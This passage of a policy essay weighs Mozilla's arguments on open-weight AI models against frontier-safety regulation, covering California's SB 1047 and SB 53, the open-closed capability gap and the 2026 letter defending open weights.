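In an interview for Artifacts' *Open it up*, Krikorian acknowledged that open models can be used for both attack and defence. He worried that if they were banned, law-abiding people would stop experimenting with them and not see the danger until a breach happened, while criminals carried on. He wanted people to build open guardrails and detection tools together instead. Such tools could protect a company that uses an open model in its products, but an attacker running a private copy can leave the guardrails out.

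Scott Alexander worries about AI takeover but is neutral on open weights, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human goals, so open models are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If those companies did find one, their lead over open models would give them time to prepare.

Alexander expects criminals to use open models for hacking, causing billions of dollars in damage, and governments to ban the models in response. He finds bioterrorism scarier but notes that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and he thinks AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would therefore probably come first and frighten governments into acting. He thinks people worried about AI should save their political influence for AI takeover,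 which might come without warning. He also thinks open weights could leave ordinary people freer, so their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

This is an argument about where to spend political effort, and Alexander himself doubts that open weights can last. He admits that bioterrorism is rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that the small warning attack might never come. He doesn't address the problem that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave the model the attackers used on people's computers.

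### Three percent or six months?

The time that closed models' lead provides depends on its size. Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report, announced in the summer of 2026, puts the performance gap between open models and the top closed ones at 3 percent. Alexander says the best open-weight model is about six months behind the closed frontier and that this lag has held for several years.

Both figures could be right, because the first compares scores and the second measures how long open models take to catch up. Suppose the best closed model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and the best open model answers 87. If the best closed model of six months ago also answered 87, the open model is about 3 percent behind in score and six months behind in time.

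For catastrophic risk, the lag is the more useful figure because it indicates how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available to everyone. Neither figure measures dangerous abilities directly. Krikorian describes the capabilities of open models as a "jagged frontier", so a small difference in average scores could hide a large difference in one skill, like the jump OpenAI's models made from constant failure to success in every completed run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network test.

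Mozilla's report also says that open models power roughly a third of real-world AI use but earn 4 percent of the revenue. Krikorian told Artifacts that the usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to different models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers, 79 percent used open models, but 51 percent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 percent for closed models.

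### Degrees of openness

Mozilla has since moved away from treating models as simply open or closed. In 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. A paper from that project appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, in 2026. Surman, who co-wrote the paper, describes it in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*.

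"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" divides an AI system into parts, including training data, code, weights and documentation, and treats the openness of each as a separate question. A developer might publish the weights but keep the data secret. The paper doesn't recommend one level of openness for every system, and leaves developers and regulators to judge the trade-offs case by case.

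As a possible compromise, a developer could publish its documentation and let outside researchers examine its data and model without putting the weights online. Seger and colleagues suggested similar arrangements in 2023 to get some of the benefits of open source with less risk. Such an arrangement would give outsiders some of the accountability Mozilla wants. But small companies would not get a model they could run and modify themselves, and the developer would still decide who could examine the data and model.

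Surman and his co-authors also argue that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the filters around it, the setting in which people use it and the rules that govern it matter just as much. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank choosing an AI system, but it helps less against someone who downloads the weights to do harm, because that person decides whether to keep the filters and how to use the model.

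## Do frontier-safety rules protect large companies?

Mozilla also objects that frontier-safety rules would benefit large companies. Surman and colleagues see the industry's talk of catastrophe and its push for licensing as self-serving. In their view, licensing would burden small and open developers most, leaving a few large companies in control and harder to hold to account.

This argument is fairly strong against licensing but weaker against the two frontier-safety bills that California has debated since Mozilla's report. Both bills exempted small developers from their main requirements, and large companies or their trade groups opposed both.

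### Motives and effects

Surman (2023) made the fullest case against licensing in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate. He warned of "regulatory moats" around the biggest companies and said a restrictive licensing regime would make a few of them the gatekeepers of AI. He linked to May 2023 testimony by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had suggested licensing AI models above a certain capability level.

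The 2024 report goes further and accuses many big technology companies of "vilifying" open approaches to promote their own models and cloud businesses. The evidence is thin, as the executive summary links to an interview with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI about the company's turn to closed research and to Mozilla's own 2023 letter. Neither could establish what "many" large companies were doing, and Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time.

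Frontier-safety rules could protect large companies even if the people who proposed them sincerely feared a pandemic. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the licence, while a startup with $10 million would spend half.

A company's warning can be true even if its motive is selfish. Companies more often have reason to hide the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did with cancer. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), cites that history as a reason to make AI companies disclose what they know. AI companies may still be acting out of self-interest when they warn of danger, because such warnings can also advertise how powerful their products are.

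Many people who warn of catastrophe don't sell closed models. Hinton and Bengio are the best-known examples. Accountable Tech (2024), a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, backed the first California bill. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) came from groups that had spent years working on the harms of social media, and they supported the second bill partly because the same companies were leading the race in AI. These groups seem to distrust large technology companies about as much as Mozilla does.

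Lawmakers can also write rules that apply only above a threshold of cost, computing power or capability. The threshold protects the typical startup, but it gives less protection to a challenger that wants to build its own frontier model, because the challenger would still need a licence.

### The rules Mozilla wants

Mozilla wants a good deal of regulation. Surman asked senators for a federal privacy law, public money for technology that protects privacy, and liability rules that reach every company involved in an AI product. The 2024 report also recommends tougher enforcement of competition law. It recommends that governments pay for computing power, since the chips for training large models cost up to $30,000 each and a model like GPT-4 needs thousands of them. Both documents recommend more transparency, partly so that regulators can trace where a harm began.

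Surman illustrated the liability problem with a company that adapts an AI lab's model into a chatbot for people with mental health problems. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the lab or the company could be at fault. He thought regulators should consider who can best fix the problem, which is usually the lab if the flaw is built into the model. He was therefore sceptical of people who would regulate only the finished application.

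Many people in the frontier-risk camp would agree, because they too want duties on the company that trains the model. The two sides also overlap on the European AI Act, where Mozilla sought binding rules for foundation models. According to the California committee, the act's default threshold for models that pose systemic risk is 10^25 computing operations in training. Both California bills set a threshold ten times higher.

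Mozilla would not exempt open source either. In a post about the European act, it wrote that openness does not remove responsibility, though duties should match what a developer can manage. It added that open weights make testing duties easier to meet, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model. But apart from the European rules, nothing on Mozilla's list deals specifically with dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons.

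### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the same month Mozilla published its report. The later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models. The bill did not require a licence, but before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol.

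Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The definition excluded harms from information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the marginal-risk test Mozilla favours.

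On 8 August Mozilla wrote to Wiener together with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models. Mozilla (2024) published the letter with an introduction that called the harms "as of now theoretical". (Wiener later told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that this was "not science fiction at all".) The letter praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but made four main objections:

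- The bill demanded "reasonable assurance" against critical harm without a clear definition.
- It made developers answer for what users did. The letter compared this to expecting the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would type a ransom note.
- From 2027 a new state body could decide which models the bill covered, and startups and universities might soon pass the existing threshold.
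- The definition of open source left out models that developers release with legal or technical limits.

The legislature addressed some of these objections. The later text requires "reasonable care", which Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls the default standard in common law. It also gives the open source community a seat on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, still warned that the bill would further concentrate the industry and make AI "less safe". It singled out only the board's power over computing thresholds, saying the board had no legal duty to update them as AI proved safe.

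That was a weak example. The bill required a state agency to revise the thresholds every year, with the board's approval, so that they covered models with a significant risk of critical harm. But the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum. Because the bill covered only models that met both the cost and the operations thresholds, cheaper computing would have removed models from its coverage. If the price of computing halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million and no longer be covered, however many operations it used.

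The bill's defenders relied heavily on this minimum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047 called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that only new legislation could change the figure. The committee added that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so downloaded copies of open models would not contain a kill switch. Wiener also responded that most smaller startups were exempt, as Ghaffary (2024) reported.

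Mozilla had a better point about modified copies. The bill required developers to consider what other people might do with copies of their models, including removing the safeguards. A company like Meta might therefore have had to keep its most capable models closed if the tests went badly. Startups rarely train $100 million models, but many build on free ones, and they would have had to pay a closed provider instead. This could have strengthened the makers of closed models even if the bill regulated no startups. Whether these effects were acceptable depends on how dangerous the models were, which the tests were meant to determine.

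The makers of closed models don't seem to have thought the bill would benefit them. Ghaffary names OpenAI among its critics, along with the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. The forum post *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*, which criticises Mozilla's stance, also lists Google, Amazon and Meta, though it is weak evidence. Their opposition counts against the idea that large companies wanted such rules for protection. It isn't conclusive, because a company may fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its rivals more, and Meta had open models to defend.

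California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

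Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out small developers, whereas Mozilla had feared that the bill would reach them. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that developers have to make models safe from the start, because nobody can enforce restrictions on how people use them afterwards.

Both sides claimed to be resisting powerful interests. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", a phrase that would fit easily into Mozilla's report. On the other side, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, complained of people who use "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence to advance their agendas.

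### SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025). The table compares SB 1047 with the version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations |
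| Developers | Any developer of such a model | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but developers must publish a risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

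SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk and fines them if they don't follow it, but it sets no standard for what the plan must contain. Frontier developers with less revenue must report serious incidents, but otherwise they mainly have to publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. *SB 53 FAQs*, which explains an earlier version of the bill, says that large open source developers would not have to control their models after release.

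A search found no Mozilla position on SB 53. The law addresses most of the complaints in Mozilla's 2024 letter, since it drops the "reasonable assurance" standard and does not require developers to certify that a model is safe. The state's technology department can recommend changes to the thresholds, but only the legislature can make them. The law also keeps CalCompute, which Mozilla liked.

SB 53 requires little of newcomers, although Anthropic's support for it might raise the suspicion that it suits incumbents. Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, by contrast, objected that the law singled out large developers and left out others whose models might be as dangerous.

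They had a point, though it also suited large companies. The committee itself expected that more efficient training could reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so an exemption that protects competition can leave a gap in safety.

### Who defends open models now?

In July 2026 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI in signing Microsoft's letter in defence of open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. The letter appeared after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and while the US government was considering restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend.

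Whatever these companies said about open models in 2024, "vilifying" no longer fairly describes their public position, but they still have commercial interests at stake. Mozilla's report gave cloud computing as a reason for large companies to attack open models. But Microsoft and Amazon also rent out computers on which customers can run open models, and Nvidia, another signatory, sells the chips, so cloud computing can also be a reason to praise open models. Surman warned the Senate in 2023 that powerful companies might co-opt open source, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, has warned that openness can disguise further consolidation.

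Anthropic did not sign. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied in Anthropic's post that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He also thought a ban would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

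Some of his other proposals invite more suspicion. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the authoritarian government he says he fears.

Mozilla has faced the same kind of accusation. In 2026 it joined Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, in asking for changes to another California law, the AI Transparency Act. They argued that its rules on revoking licences conflict with open source licences, which are permanent. In a template letter to legislators, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, said these companies appeared to be "purposely misunderstanding" open source licensing to oppose the law. Legislators would have to read the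 bill and the licences to settle that, since they can't judge who is right from the companies' interests.

### Is mandatory testing a licence?

Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He speaks approvingly of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks the idea is close to a consensus, but the letter Mozilla signed doesn't mention mandatory testing and warns against "premature restrictions" on open models.

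Mozilla's earlier statements are compatible with such tests. Surman told the Senate that requiring all projects, open source or not, to meet minimum criteria for responsible release was different from effectively banning open source. Mozilla's argument that open weights make testing easier also supports Amodei's case.

Whether testing amounts to licensing depends on what happens when a model fails. Amodei's post doesn't specify who would run the tests or which results would stop a release. If developers only had to test their models and publish the results, the rule would resemble SB 53, and Mozilla's objection about gatekeepers would barely apply. If a government agency had to approve the results first, developers of the most capable models would need a licence to release them.

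The exemption would remove most of the worry about cost. A $2 million test would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. But a closed model might pass a test that an open model with the same abilities fails. If both can give expert help with making a virus, the closed model might pass because its developer filters requests and watches for misuse, while users can remove the open model's filters.

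The test would then leave the closed model with one fewer competitor. Mozilla could fairly complain about the effect on the market, but the difference in risk would be real. Its case would be stronger if it asked for independent testers, published criteria and a comparison with what closed models already allow. Amodei himself points to research on training methods that might make open-weight models safer, which could help more of them pass.

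He also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part. Otherwise American developers of open models would face tests that their Chinese competitors could avoid, and the developer of Kimi K3 might benefit.
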